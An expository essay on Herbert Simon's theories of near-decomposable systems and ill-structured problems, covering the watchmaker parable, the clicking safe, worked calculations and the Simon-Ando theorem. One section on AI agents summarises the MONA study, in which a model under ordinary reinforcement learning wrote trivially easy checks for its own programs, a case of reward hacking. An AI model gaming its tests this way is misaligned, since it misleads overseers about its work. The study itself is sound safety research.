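# Near-decomposability and ill-structured problems in Herbert Simon's theory of complex systems

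## What did Simon claim about complex systems and problem solving?

A system is nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly within each subsystem and weakly, but not negligibly, between subsystems. Herbert A. Simon (1916–2001), an American social scientist, built a general account of complexity around this property in *The Architecture of Complexity*, which he read to the American Philosophical Society in April 1962 and published that December. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), he argued that people cope with vague, open-ended tasks by working on a changing series of small, definite ones. The later paper does not cite the earlier one, but both rely on a decision maker who can work on only a little information at a time, however much is stored in memory.

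Simon trained as a political scientist and received the 1978 Nobel Prize in economics for research on decision-making inside organisations, according to *Herbert Alexander Simon* in The Concise Encyclopedia of Economics. He also won the Turing Award in computer science and helped found artificial intelligence and cognitive science. When a student asked about this range of interests, Simon explained that he was a monomaniac about decision-making, according to the biographical note *Herbert Simon, 1916--2001*.

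### Bounded rationality

Simon called choice under such limits bounded rationality. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), he lists what the economists' classical model requires of a person: knowledge of every alternative, the ability to compute the consequences of each, certainty about how to value those consequences, and a single scale on which to compare them. Nobody can meet these requirements even in chess, where both players can see the whole board. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* repeats Simon's estimate that an exact calculation of the best move would have to cover more positions than there are molecules in the universe.

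Simon first met this difficulty in 1934–35, when he studied Milwaukee's public playgrounds, which the school board and the city's public works department ran jointly. The two administrators seemed to agree on the programme's purpose, but they continually quarrelled over how much to spend on maintaining the grounds and how much on supervising play. According to Simon's economics books, they should have shifted money until an extra dollar did equal good in either use. They could not do this because nobody knew how much good a dollar did in either. So each man turned to a more immediate goal. The public works administrator saw a playground as a green space in a grey city, while the recreation administrator saw it as a place where children played with adult help.

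Later evidence supported this. Simon and his colleague Dearborn examined how business executives had read the same company case. Sales and accounting executives mostly saw a sales problem, while manufacturing executives saw a problem of internal organisation.

Simon names three procedures that make an intractable decision tractable. The first is satisficing, or searching until an option is good enough. The second is replacing a remote goal with subgoals whose achievement people can observe and measure. The third is dividing the decision among specialists and coordinating them through lines of communication and authority. The Milwaukee case had already shown the drawback of the last two, since people who pursue separate subgoals can each do well by their own standards and still disagree about the whole.

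In 1962, Simon used this limit to help explain how organisations are structured. He observed that a person can carry on only one conversation at a time, so nobody can interact closely with very many others, and one would expect dense clusters of people with sparser links between them. In 1973, he used the same limit to explain why problems look vague. A solver may have an enormous memory, but only a small part of it can affect the work in any short period, so Simon expected the problem to keep changing as new parts came into use.

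Simon also cared so much about limits because we can learn about a mind or an organisation only where it adapts imperfectly. In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1996), he remarks that a perfectly rational agent's behaviour would show what the environment required and nothing about the agent's mental make-up.

### Hierarchy and near-decomposability

Simon defines a complex system, roughly, as one with many parts that interact in ways that are not simple. Someone who knows the parts and the laws of their interaction will still find it hard to work out what the whole will do. He meant this as a practical point, not a metaphysical one.

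Simon defines a hierarchy as a system made of subsystems that are themselves made of subsystems, down to some lowest level. That level depends on the investigator. An astronomer may treat a star as elementary, while one biologist stops at the cell and another at the protein molecule. In everyday usage, a hierarchy also has somebody in charge. Simon drops this condition and uses "formal hierarchy" for arrangements of bosses and subordinates. Organs, tissues and cells form a hierarchy in the broad sense, as do the chapters, paragraphs and sentences of a book.

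A firm with departments for sales, production and accounts shows how near-decomposability differs from hierarchy. The firm is a hierarchy because it has parts within parts. It is also nearly decomposable if its accountants deal with each other all day but with the factory floor only occasionally. Those occasional dealings still matter, since a doubling of sales orders affects production. But the production department mostly needs to know the total, not which salesperson telephoned which customer. If the links between departments were weak enough to ignore completely, Simon would call the system decomposable rather than nearly decomposable. His example is a rare gas, whose molecules a physicist can treat as independent for many purposes.

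Coupling is the degree to which the best choice in one part of a system depends on choices made in another. A module is a part of a system or task that is meant to be worked on separately, even if its coupling to other parts is strong. Suppose the firm gives pricing to one team and production planning to another. The best price depends on how many units the factory can make, and the best production plan depends on the price, so the coupling is strong even though the teams are separate. If the teams rarely speak, a count of their messages would make them look nearly independent, despite how much their decisions depend on each other.

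### Problem solving as search

After discussing watches and organisms, the 1962 paper turns to thought, starting with mathematical proof. Someone looking for a proof starts with axioms and theorems already proved, then applies allowed transformations to obtain new expressions, which can be transformed in turn. Simon compares this to finding a way through a maze. He and others later called the maze a problem space, meaning the set of states a solver can consider and the moves between them.

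Blind wandering would take far too long, so the search has to be selective. Part of the selectivity comes from experience, since a path that solved a similar problem is worth trying again. The rest comes from feedback along the way. The solver looks at each new expression for signs of progress, pushes on where there are some and gives up where there are none. A partial result that the solver can recognise as progress does the job of a stable intermediate form, a partly finished assembly or result that survives an interruption and leaves something to build on later. (Simon introduces the idea with a parable of two watchmakers, only one of whom builds in subassemblies.)

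Simon also answered a puzzle from Plato's *Meno* about how anyone can recognise the solution to a problem without already knowing it. He argued that a problem describes the state the solver wants, as a blueprint describes a building. The solver lacks the recipe, a sequence of actions that leads to that state, but can try one and compare the outcome with the blueprint. The solver can therefore recognise success without having known the recipe beforehand. This test is only as good as the blueprint, an issue Simon takes up in the 1973 paper.

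A well-structured problem has a definite test for solutions and a problem space fixed in advance, and both can be used with a practical amount of computation. The puzzle of ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river is well structured because the solver can list the legal crossings at the start and can tell when everyone has crossed.

An ill-structured problem lacks some of these features for the solver. An architect designing an original house has no definite test of a good house and no complete list of the possible shapes and materials to choose from.

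### Four claims that can come apart

In *The Architect of Complexity*, a commentary on the 1962 paper, Levin praises the paper for combining complexity, hierarchy, modularity and near-decomposability. Combining these ideas makes it easy to accept several claims on the evidence for one. Four claims are worth considering separately, three from 1962 and one from 1973.

*Complex systems are usually hierarchical.* Simon supports this with examples from particle physics to music, and with an argument about time. Systems that can form through stable intermediate stages arise much faster than systems that cannot, so among possible complex forms "hierarchies are the ones that have the time to evolve." But he defines hierarchy so broadly that it is hard to say what a non-hierarchical complex system would look like. He counts a diamond as a very flat hierarchy and admits even a nylon molecule, a plain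 chain of identical units, as a limiting case. The claim is more informative if each level must contain a small or moderate number of subsystems, but the argument about time does not show that, and Simon acknowledges that a fuller theory would have to explain the number.

*Hierarchies are usually nearly decomposable.* Knowing that a system has parts within parts does not tell us how strongly those parts affect one another. Simon first says that "at least some kinds" of hierarchic systems can be approximated as nearly decomposable, but a few pages later he says without qualification that hierarchies have this property. His evidence supports only the more cautious claim. The mathematics he cites establishes how a system behaves if it is nearly decomposable, but whether a given system has the property is an empirical question. He grants that such systems are a tiny fraction of all imaginable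 ones, but holds that they are common in nature. He also notes an exception in the economy, where most industries deal heavily with only a few others but household consumption has strong links to nearly all of them.

*Problem solving works through recognisable partial results.* This claim depends on the solver receiving a signal of progress, which can be missing even when the parts of a problem are independent. The characters of a random password are independent, but a login page that accepts or rejects only the whole password doesn't show that the first three are right. A solver can also receive a signal when the parts depend heavily on one another, as chess pieces do, since a player can often tell that a position has improved. Simon knew that such signals may mislead. A chess program picks the move that scores best on an approximate measure of advantage, and that move can be far from the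 one that wins the game.

Simon proposes that two familiar components are enough to handle ill-structured problems. One solves the current well-structured problem. The other notices features of the situation, retrieves relevant knowledge from memory and alters the problem accordingly. Writing for researchers in artificial intelligence, he concludes that their programs could be extended to ill-structured problems without any fundamentally new invention. He does not offer a proof. He points out that "ill-structured" is a leftover category, defined by what it lacks, and that it is next to impossible to show that such a category holds nothing unexplained. He also concedes that his colleagues had little experience with the very large memories his scheme requires.

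This last claim could be true even if near-decomposability were rare. The same two components would still operate in a strongly coupled problem, but changes in one part would more often undo what had been settled in another. Simon describes this happening to architects. A world full of nearly decomposable systems could also contain problems that give solvers no usable sign of progress. Having parts within parts is little evidence that a piece of work will divide, so anyone who wants to know has to check separately how strongly the parts are coupled and whether partial results show progress.

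### Why ask this of AI?

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, which are other programs, over many steps to complete a task. *SHM-Agents* (2026), a paper on monitoring the condition of engineering structures, explains that tools matter because a language model by itself mostly produces text. Developers often use several agents together. The teaching text *Natural Language Processing* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which a supervisor agent analyses a request, decides what subtasks it involves and hands them to specialised workers. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) calls this division of complex tasks the primary advantage of such systems.

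That is close to Simon's third remedy for limited minds, and some people who build agents have noticed the similarity. In *Artificial Organisations*, Waites (2026) compares a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, to the bounded attention of a human decision maker, and cites Simon's 1962 paper to explain why divided structures cope. The comparison is a fair reason to try dividing the work, but it isn't evidence that the work divides well, because the worker's limits don't make the parts of the task any less dependent on each other.

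Another reason comes from AI safety. If long projects split into short pieces, a system trained or rewarded only on short pieces could carry them out. Some researchers would welcome this because a system rewarded for the final outcome of a long project has an incentive to plan across the whole project, and its plan may include steps its overseers would reject if they understood them.

In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind develop one such proposal. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model by reward, adding expected later rewards to the present one. MONA rewards each step only for its immediate result and for an overseer's forecast of how useful it will prove. In one test, a model wrote checks for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write checks that were trivially easy to pass, while MONA did not, and the MONA-trained model's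 programs did better on separate, high-quality checks. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the agent earns less reward, almost by definition, and would struggle to find anything like "Move 37", a winning move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts at the time. They advised against using MONA on the systems that existed when they wrote.

The size of that disadvantage depends partly on the work. An overseer can judge each step largely on its merits when the pieces are weakly coupled and progress is easy to recognise. But when an early choice is useful only in combination with many later ones, the overseer has to foresee the combination, and will not reward any plan they cannot foresee. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step the largest unit that people can evaluate accurately. Whether research and engineering divide into units of that size depends on the structure of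 the work, which Simon's two theories bear on directly.

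## Why do stable intermediate parts make complex things quicker to build?

Simon used a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, to explain why hierarchies are so common. Both made fine watches of about 1,000 parts, and customers often phoned them. Tempus assembled each watch in one run, so if he put down an unfinished one to answer the phone, it fell apart and he had to start again. Hora designed his watches so that every ten parts formed a subassembly that held together by itself. Ten of these made a larger subassembly, and ten of the larger ones made a watch. When Hora answered the phone, he lost only his work on the current subassembly. He prospered, while Tempus got more calls as he pleased more customers and eventually lost his shop.

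### How much time does Hora save?

Simon supposes a fixed probability of 0.01 that the phone will ring while a watchmaker is adding any one part. He estimates that Tempus then takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies per watch (100 small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself), while Tempus has to complete one. Tempus loses about 100 parts' worth of work at each interruption and Hora loses about five, a ratio of 20. Tempus finishes only about 44 attempts in a million and Hora finishes nine in ten, so Tempus needs about 20,000 times as many attempts for each completed assembly. Multiplying 20 by 20,000 and dividing by 111 gives roughly 3,600, which Simon rounds up.

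That is about twice the true figure. Let E(n) be the average number of part-additions, counting the interrupted ones, that it takes to get n parts together without a break. The watchmaker first has to reach n − 1 parts, which takes E(n − 1) additions, and then tries one more. With probability p the phone rings during that last addition and he is back at the beginning, with E(n) additions still ahead of him. So

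E(n) = E(n − 1) + 1 + p × E(n)

and, since E(0) = 0, this works out as

E(n) = ((1 − p)^(−n) − 1) / p.

Tempus must add 1,000 parts in a row without interruption, which takes about 2,316,000 additions when p is 0.01. Each of Hora's ten-part assemblies takes about 10.6 additions, and all 111 take about 1,174. Tempus therefore needs a little under 2,000 times as many additions as Hora. Simon's calculation is right for Tempus, but it counts five parts for every attempt by Hora. That is the figure for an interrupted attempt, while most of Hora's attempts succeed and use ten parts.

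A factor of two hardly matters in a parable. The value of p matters a great deal, as the same formula shows.

| Chance of interruption per part (p) | Additions for Tempus | Additions for Hora | Tempus's time divided by Hora's | Best subassembly size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2,316,000 | 1,174 | about 2,000 | about 14 |
| 0.001 | 1,720 | 1,116 | 1.5 | about 45 |
| 0.0001 | 1,052 | 1,111 | 0.95 | about 141 |

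How often Tempus finishes a watch depends on how many calls he can expect in the time it takes to build one, which is 1,000 times p. If he can expect ten calls, he almost never finishes. If he can expect one, he finishes more than a third of his attempts. At a tenth of a call per watch he usually works undisturbed, and Hora's method becomes slightly slower because Hora also has to add each finished subassembly to a larger one. Even with the phone disconnected, Hora needs 1,110 additions to Tempus's 1,000. The two methods take equally long when the phone rings about once in 4,800 additions.

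The last column of the table comes from balancing the extra work of joining subassemblies against the work lost to interruptions. If every assembly has s parts, the joins add about 1/s to the work and the interruptions add about ps/2. Larger assemblies reduce the first amount and raise the second, and the total is smallest when s is near the square root of 2/p. Hora doesn't need to know p very accurately, since at p = 0.01 his subassemblies of ten take only about 1 per cent more time than the best size would. But if interruptions become a hundred times rarer, the best size becomes ten times larger. At p = 0.0001 Hora could still beat Tempus narrowly by making seven subassemblies of about 143 parts, which would take about 1,015 additions in total. So as interruptions become rarer, small subassemblies save less time and eventually add more than they save, although a few large ones may still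 be worth making.

In a lot of real work, the danger is a mistake that shows up only when somebody tests the finished piece. The worker then has to redo the whole piece, and the average number of parts placed to get a working piece of n parts rises to n/(1 − p)^n, where p is the chance of a mistake with each part. At p = 0.01, Tempus is nearly 19,000 times slower than Hora, and the best subassembly shrinks to about ten parts. Rarer mistakes still favour longer pieces, and at p = 0.0001 the two watchmakers take almost the same time. The calculation assumes that the test catches every mistake. If it misses one, the faulty subassembly still holds together when Hora puts it down, and the fault goes into the watch.

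The speed in Simon's watchmaker story comes more from stability than from grouping. If the chance of interruption at each addition is 1% (p = 0.01), a third watchmaker whose unfinished watch held together after every part would need about 1,010 additions. That is fewer than Hora needs, and she would have no use for subassemblies of ten. Simon could count her watch as a hierarchy, as he does the nylon molecule, but then the claim that hierarchies form fastest would be close to true by definition.

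### The safe that clicks

Simon's second example, which he credits to D. P. Simon, is a safe with ten dials. Each dial has 100 settings, so there are 100^10 possible combinations. A burglar trying them blindly would have to test about half of them on average, or 5 × 10^19. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks when it reaches the correct setting, the burglar can set one dial at a time, with about 50 tries for each, and open the safe after about 500 tries.

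The safe example shows a different kind of saving from the watchmaker story. Hora and Tempus both know where every part goes, and Hora's method saves finished work that he would otherwise lose. The clicks shorten the burglar's search by showing him which settings to keep. Simon acknowledged in a footnote that the watchmakers' parts come together in the right order while the burglar searches at random, and he was unsure which was the better model of biological evolution. He thought the watchmakers gave a very conservative estimate of the saving, while the safe might give an excessive one because it treats all arrangements as equally likely.

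The clicks save fewer tries when more dials must be correct before one sounds. The burglar would need about 25,000 tries if the safe clicked only when both dials of a pair were correct, and about ten billion if it clicked only when five dials were correct together. An evaluator, a program that tests or scores proposed solutions, can provide similar feedback, but it too may give none until a great many choices are right.

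The dials also have to be independent, so that a correct setting stays correct whatever happens on the other nine. If turning the second dial changed the correct setting of the first, the burglar would have to go back and reset it, and an early click would help much less.

Preserving work through interruptions and showing progress are separate kinds of help, and mathematical work can have either without the other. A lemma stays proved even if the mathematician sets it aside for a year, but it may turn out to have nothing to do with the theorem, in which case it was never a true sign of progress. A promising line of attack that the mathematician has not written down is a strong sign of progress, but an interrupted mathematician may forget it. Simon conflates the two kinds of help when he likens recognisable progress to a stable subassembly. Both can shorten the work, so explaining why a particular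 project goes faster in pieces requires finding out which of them is present.

### Evolution without a watchmaker

The parable came from a calculation about evolution. In 1955, H. Jacobson estimated how long life would take to arise, assuming that the expected time to reach a state is inversely proportional to the state's probability. The estimated times were so long that the origin of life looked rather improbable. Simon observed that Jacobson had left out stable subassemblies, and that including them made the estimates much smaller.

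To apply the parable to nature, Simon replaces the workshop with a small volume of space into which parts drift at a steady rate. At each step there is a probability p that the parts will disperse before another arrives, unless they have already formed something stable. Combinations form at random, without a planner, and the stable ones last long enough to become parts of larger ones. They don't have to be stable forever or in all conditions; many biological forms hold together only while they have an outside source of energy, ultimately the sun.

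If each level of the hierarchy combines about s components, each level takes about the same time, proportional to 1/(1 − p)^s. A system of n elements has about logₛ n levels, so the total time grows only with the logarithm of the system's size. Simon suggests, "with more illustrative than literal intent", that many-celled organisms might have taken about as long to evolve from single cells as single cells took to evolve from large molecules.

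Hora's working time grows roughly in proportion to the number of parts, because a watch with twice as many parts needs about twice as many subassemblies and he makes them one at a time. Time grows logarithmically only if all the subassemblies at one level form at the same time, as molecules in a pond can. A workshop with a hundred assistants could come close to this if they did not have to keep consulting one another.

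Simon did not take the numbers seriously as biology. He thought his assumptions understated the advantage of hierarchy, probably by a large factor, because they made large unstable assemblies too easy to complete. He also applied the idea, more playfully, to empires. Philip put together Macedonia and left it to Alexander, who joined it to Persia and other existing states. When Alexander died, his empire broke into some of the large pieces he had built it from. He had found conquest much harder on the Scythian and Indian frontiers, where there were no large stable states to take over. Simon left it to historians to decide whether anything could be learned from this.

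Forty years later, Simon (2002) made a different argument about biology in *Near decomposability and the speed of evolution*. He observes that many-celled organisms are nearly decomposable. He argues that organisms with this property gain fitness much faster than others under the usual mutation, crossover (the mixing of genetic material) and natural selection, and therefore reproduce faster. This would explain why all many-celled organisms seem to have this structure.

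The 1962 argument about assembling a system requires only stable subassemblies, but the 2002 argument about improving a working system also requires them to be weakly coupled. If Hora's subassemblies were stable but their designs depended closely on one another, a stronger mainspring would require changes throughout the rest of the watch. He would still lose little work when the phone rang, but he could not improve his watches one subassembly at a time.

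Egidi and Marengo, in *Cognition, Institutions, Near Decomposability*, connect the two arguments by treating an interruption as one kind of damage. In a nearly decomposable system, damage tends to stay inside the part where it happens. Most random changes are also damage, and a system that adapts by trial and error has to survive many of them to find the few that help. Egidi and Marengo illustrate the benefit of good building blocks with monkeys trying to produce a line of Shakespeare. Monkeys with pencil and paper will make scribbles, those with typewriters will at least make strings of letters, and those with tiles that have English words on them may occasionally make a short sentence. But the typewriter also rules out some results, such as a drawing by Leonardo, which monkeys with pencils could in principle produce.

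A small model in Frenken and Mendritzki's *Optimal modularity* (2011) gives the 2002 argument some mathematical support. The model system has nine elements, each with two possible settings. If every element affects all the others, the only sure way to find the best design is to test all 512 combinations. Frenken and Mendritzki then divide the elements into three modules of three and add three interface standards, extra settings through which the modules affect one another. For each of the eight ways to set the standards, designers can search the three modules at the same time in eight trials, so the whole search takes 64 trials. But with nine single-element modules and nine standards, the search takes 1,024 trials, twice as many as with no division. With one layer of standards, the search is fastest when the number of modules is about the square root of the number of elements.

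Frenken and Mendritzki do not count the time it takes to devise the modular design. They also note that the best modular design may be worse than the best undivided one, because the quicker search covers fewer possibilities. In their model this gap becomes negligible for sufficiently large systems. They report that other models give conflicting results on whether it is better to have too many modules than too few. Their result supports Simon's claim about speed for a designer who already has a good set of modules and can coordinate changes to the standards between them.

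Biologists still do not agree on why modularity evolved. Being easier to improve may benefit an organism's descendants many generations later, but selection acts on the organisms alive now, so that benefit may be too indirect to explain how modular living things are. Modularity may also have evolved because connections take resources to build and maintain. In computer simulations, networks evolve to be considerably more modular when selection penalises connections as well as rewarding performance. This pressure would produce modules even if nothing interrupted their assembly.

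### Objections to the argument

Watson and Pollack, in *Modular Interdependency in Complex Dynamical Systems*, make the most detailed criticism of these examples. They accept that each contains something useful, but argue that none shows near-decomposability helping evolution to find good designs. The watchmaker example has a real hierarchy but no search. The burglar does search, but the dials are completely independent, so a hierarchy doesn't help. To show this, they imagine a safe with 100 clicking dials in ten groups, and a bigger click whenever a whole group is right. The burglar needs about 5,000 tries with or without the bigger clicks. They argue that if evolution gets a reward for each stable piece of a watch, rewards for the larger assemblies are redundant in the same way.

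This seems right about evolutionary search, but it doesn't change the arithmetic of lost work. Larger subassemblies can protect Hora from interruptions even if a searcher would learn nothing new from them. The amount of protection depends on the size of the watch. If Hora skipped the middle level and joined his 100 small subassemblies in one run, he would need about 1,230 additions at p = 0.01, compared with 1,174 with the middle level in place. With a watch of 10,000 parts, he would have to join 1,000 small subassemblies in one run, and would have the same problem as Tempus.

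The 2002 argument partly answers Watson and Pollack, because it is about mutation and selection and does not rely on the analogy with watches. But they also question whether modules have to be weakly coupled. An engine, for example, is a module of a car, yet the car depends on it. They construct a system in which the best state of each module depends strongly on the others, and find that step-by-step improvement has difficulty with it. Under certain circumstances, such a system can evolve easily through sexual recombination, which can exchange whole adapted modules between individuals.

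Foss (2006), in *Simon on Hierarchy*, is uneasy about Simon's tendency to rate hierarchy and organisation above markets, and sees the 1962 paper as an example. He cites Philip Agre's argument that the paper arose as a critique of general systems theory, which had tried to put self-organisation above hierarchy. Whatever Simon's motives were, the mechanism in the paper does not favour managerial authority over markets. Parts that meet at random and stay together when they are stable are organising themselves, and firms trading in a market could form stable combinations in the same way. Hora plans his watches, but he is only an illustration of the process, which does not require a planner.

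Hora also starts with a design that has stable subassemblies. People starting on a new problem often lack such a design, and Simon does not count the time Hora spent finding his. At p = 0.01 this omission hardly matters, because Hora saves more than two million additions on every watch. At p = 0.001 he saves about 600. If the redesign took as much work as 60,000 additions, he would have to make about 100 watches to recover that work, and somebody who wanted only one watch would do better to copy Tempus. For some products, there may be no design whose subassemblies hold together.

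People who do not know the right subassemblies have to guess. Egidi and Marengo accept that people with limited powers of calculation must divide hard problems, but warn that treating the pieces as independent almost always ignores some real connections, which leads to systematic mistakes. Brusoni, Marengo and colleagues (2004), in *The Value and Costs of Modularity*, find that finer modules make search faster but usually trap it in a solution that is not the best. Egidi and Marengo add that the parts of an economy most often come from dividing something that was once whole, and an account of separate parts coming together does not explain where those divisions fall.

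Because hierarchies save time, we should expect many of them where interruptions are frequent. This reason is weaker where interruptions are rare or there is plenty of time. Hierarchies may also be easier to notice. But things that are built faster are not necessarily better. Tempus's watches may have kept better time than Hora's, and customers would still have found only Hora's in the shops.

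## How does a nearly decomposable system behave over short and long periods?

In a nearly decomposable system, each subsystem settles down internally long before its neighbours have much effect on it. Over short periods, it behaves almost as if it were alone. Over long periods, its neighbours do affect it, but only through a summary of their condition, such as a total or an average. Ando and Simon, who had economics in mind, proved this in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (1961). Economists often study one market as if the rest of the economy stood still, and the proof gave them grounds for ignoring the weak links to other markets.

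The Simon-Ando theorem describes how an existing system behaves over time, whereas the watchmaker story is about how a system comes into existence.

### Four cubicles in two rooms

Simon illustrates near-decomposability with the flow of heat through a building. Iwasaki and Bhandari's *Formal Basis for Commonsense Abstraction of Dynamic Systems* describes a version in which the outer walls let no heat through, the walls between rooms let a little through, and the thin partitions inside each room let a lot through.

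A very small building is enough to show the effect. Room A contains cubicles A1 and A2, and room B contains B1 and B2. Two cubicles in the same room exchange heat at a rate of 1, while any two cubicles in different rooms exchange it at a rate of 0.01. The temperature of A1 therefore changes at the rate

(A2 − A1) + 0.01 × (B1 − A1) + 0.01 × (B2 − A1).

The coefficients for all four cubicles form a matrix, in which each row lists the influences on one cubicle.

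| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | −1.02 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| **A2** | 1 | −1.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| **B1** | 0.01 | 0.01 | −1.02 | 1 |
| **B2** | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | −1.02 |

The rooms appear as two blocks of large numbers along the diagonal, and the weak links are the small numbers outside the blocks. If those small numbers were zero, the system would be decomposable.

Suppose that A1 starts at 30 degrees, A2 at 10, B1 at 20 and B2 at 0. Subtracting the equation for A2 from the equation for A1 shows that the gap between them shrinks at 2.02 times its current size. The exchange inside the room contributes 2, because whatever A1 loses A2 gains, and the other room contributes 0.02. The average temperature of room A does not depend on exchanges inside the room, which cancel out. It changes at 0.02 times the difference between the two averages, and so does room B's, in the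 opposite direction. The difference between the averages therefore shrinks at only 0.04 times its current size. After time t,

gap inside room A = 20 × e^(−2.02t)

difference between the room averages = 10 × e^(−0.04t).

The temperature gap inside room A halves every 0.34 units of time, and the difference between the two rooms' averages halves every 17. At time 2, the gap inside room A is about 0.35 degrees, while the averages still differ by about 9.2. The four cubicles are then at about 19.8, 19.4, 10.6 and 10.2 degrees.

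Somebody who wants to predict the temperature of A1 could simplify the problem either by ignoring room B or by ignoring the differences inside each room and tracking only the two rooms' average temperatures.

| Time | True temperature of A1 | Error from ignoring room B | Error from using only the room averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.00 | 0 | 10.00 |
| 0.5 | 23.54 | 0.14 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 21.13 | 0.22 | 1.33 |
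| 2 | 19.79 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 19.09 | 0.91 | under 0.001 |
| 25 | 16.84 | 3.16 | under 0.001 |
| 100 | 15.09 | 4.91 | under 0.001 |

The first shortcut is more accurate until about time 1.7, when both are wrong by about a third of a degree. After that, the second is more accurate, and one thermometer per room is enough. Each cubicle is then close to its room's average, and the future averages depend only on the present ones, so two readings can replace four.

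This building is a special case because every cubicle has the same links to the other room. Suppose instead that heat passes between the rooms only through a thin patch of wall between A2 and B1, at a rate of 0.04, the same total as before. Room A is warmer on average, so based on the averages it should cool. But A2 starts at 10 degrees and B1 at 20, so heat first flows into room A, and its average rises for about a third of a unit of time. Once the heat has spread within each room, it flows from room A to room B as expected, but room A is then about 0.2 degrees warmer than predicted from the averages. In most systems, a summary of a subsystem becomes reliable only after the subsystem has settled.

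### What Simon and Ando proved

The theorem applies to linear systems, in which doubling every temperature difference would double every flow. Iwasaki and Bhandari write the matrix as P = P* + εC, where P* contains only the blocks, ε is a small number and C gives the pattern of the weak links. Most later authors state the theorem for Markov chains, in which something jumps at random among states and the chance of each jump depends only on the present state. The mathematics is the same as for the building, except that the probability of finding a wandering particle in each cubicle replaces the cubicle's temperature.

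Yu, Delvenne and colleagues (2020) give a modern statement and proof in *Severability of mesoscale components and local time scales in dynamical networks*. For any given blocks and required accuracy of prediction, there is a threshold of link strength and a time T such that two approximations hold whenever the links between blocks are weaker than the threshold. Until T, each block moves as it would without those links. After T, the proportions inside each block stay nearly constant, and the block totals follow a small system with one variable per block.

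The theorem applies if the links are weak enough, but it does not show that the links in any particular building are that weak. Yu and colleagues point out that the threshold depends on the details of every block, so nobody can check the condition by looking at only one part of the system.

Iwasaki and Bhandari describe the resulting movement in four stages. The cubicles in each room first even out in temperature, and each room reaches internal balance. Each room's temperature then changes as a unit, and finally the whole building reaches one temperature. Hartfiel (1996), in *Proof of the Simon-Ando Theorem*, describes the same process in terms of a particle's chances of being in each state after many steps. The particle's starting position within its block soon stops affecting those chances, and much later so does the block it started in.

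Replacing each subsystem with one number requires two further conditions. First, one rate of decay in each subsystem has to be slower than the others, because a subsystem with several variables has several rates and the summary follows the slowest. Second, each subsystem's slowest rate has to be slower than the remaining rates of all the other subsystems, a condition Iwasaki and Bhandari take from the Belgian computer scientist P. J. Courtois's 1977 book *Decomposability*. The building meets both conditions because each room, if sealed, would have a rate of 0 for its average, which would never change, and a rate of 2 for the gap between its cubicles.

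The summary can be a total instead of an average. Iwasaki and Bhandari give an invented example of four species in two pairs, with strong effects inside each pair and effects of 0.003 or less between pairs. The slow rates of the pairs are about 0.57 and 2.6, and the fast rates are between 47 and 50. The first pair therefore soon settles into fixed proportions, with one species making up about 32% of the total and the other 68%. From then on, the pair's total is enough to calculate both populations.

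One summary variable cannot describe a subsystem that has two slow rates. Iwasaki and Bhandari extend the method by using one summary variable for each slow rate. For example, a room with a thick partition across the middle would need two thermometers. This still saves work if the room has fifty cubicles, but not if it has only two.

### How large is the error?

Ignoring the weak links causes an error that grows with time and with the strength of the links. In the building, the predicted average for room A is wrong by about 0.2 degrees after one unit of time and about 0.4 after two. With links twice as strong, these errors would be about twice as large. Stronger links also make the other room matter sooner, which leaves less time for the cubicles to settle. If the links were ten times weaker, the two shortcuts would be equally good at about time 2.6, with errors of only 0.05 degrees. If they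 were ten times stronger, the shortcuts would be equally good at about time 0.8, but with errors of about 1.7 degrees, so there would be no time at which both were accurate.

Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, found that the accuracy of the Simon-Ando approximation depends on the strongest coupling between subsystems, how sensitive each subsystem is to small changes, and how hard it would be to divide each subsystem further. A subsystem that nearly falls into two halves settles slowly, which makes it hard to summarise. Courtois also derived a procedure for more accurate estimates. Truffet (2016), in *Near Complete Decomposability*, gives the error of Courtois's basic method as proportional to the maximum coupling, and notes that other methods reduce it to higher powers of the coupling. With a coupling of 0.01, an error proportional to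 the square of the coupling would be about a hundred times smaller, if the other constants stayed the same.

*Quasi Lumpability, Lower-Bounding Coupling Matrices, and Nearly Completely Decomposable Markov Chains*, by Dayar and Stewart, reprints a matrix of Courtois's in which blocks settle internally much faster than probability moves between them. The matrix has eight states in three blocks, and the chance of leaving a block is at most one in a thousand at each step. In the block that settles most slowly, internal differences shrink by about a quarter at each step, so about 0.3% of them remain after 20 steps. By then, at most 2% of the probability has left any block.

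Michel and Siegle (2024), in *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains*, give a more general error bound that does not assume weak links. The total error after time t is at most the error in the initial summary plus t times a mismatch, which measures how differently the summary and the full system move at a given instant. In the original building, the mismatch is zero because every cubicle has the same links to the other room. If each room starts at an even temperature, the two averages therefore stay exact.

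With the thin patch of wall, the mismatch is 0.04. If we follow a wandering particle instead of heat, the bound reaches 2 at time 50. This is the largest possible total error between two sets of probabilities, so the bound is useless by then. But if the particle is equally likely to start in either cubicle of room A, the actual error stays below 0.02. The bound adds up the mismatch at each instant and ignores the continued mixing between cubicles, which removes most of the error.

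*Finding the Smallest Possible Exact Aggregation of a Markov Chain* (2025) shows that near-decomposability alone does not guarantee an error smaller than the general bound. If the summary comes from the Arnoldi iteration, a standard numerical procedure, the error for a nearly decomposable chain can be exactly as large as that bound allows. A better bound also requires a summary that suits the blocks.

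Shpak, Stadler and colleagues, in *Simon-Ando Decomposability and Fitness Landscapes*, model a population with 32 possible genotypes, each with its own rate of reproduction, and compare two ways of summarizing it as two groups. Predicting how the group totals will change requires knowing how common each genotype is within its group. The Simon-Ando method uses the proportions each group would settle into by itself. The alternative is a least-squares formula, which for simple totals amounts to treating all genotypes in a group as equally common.

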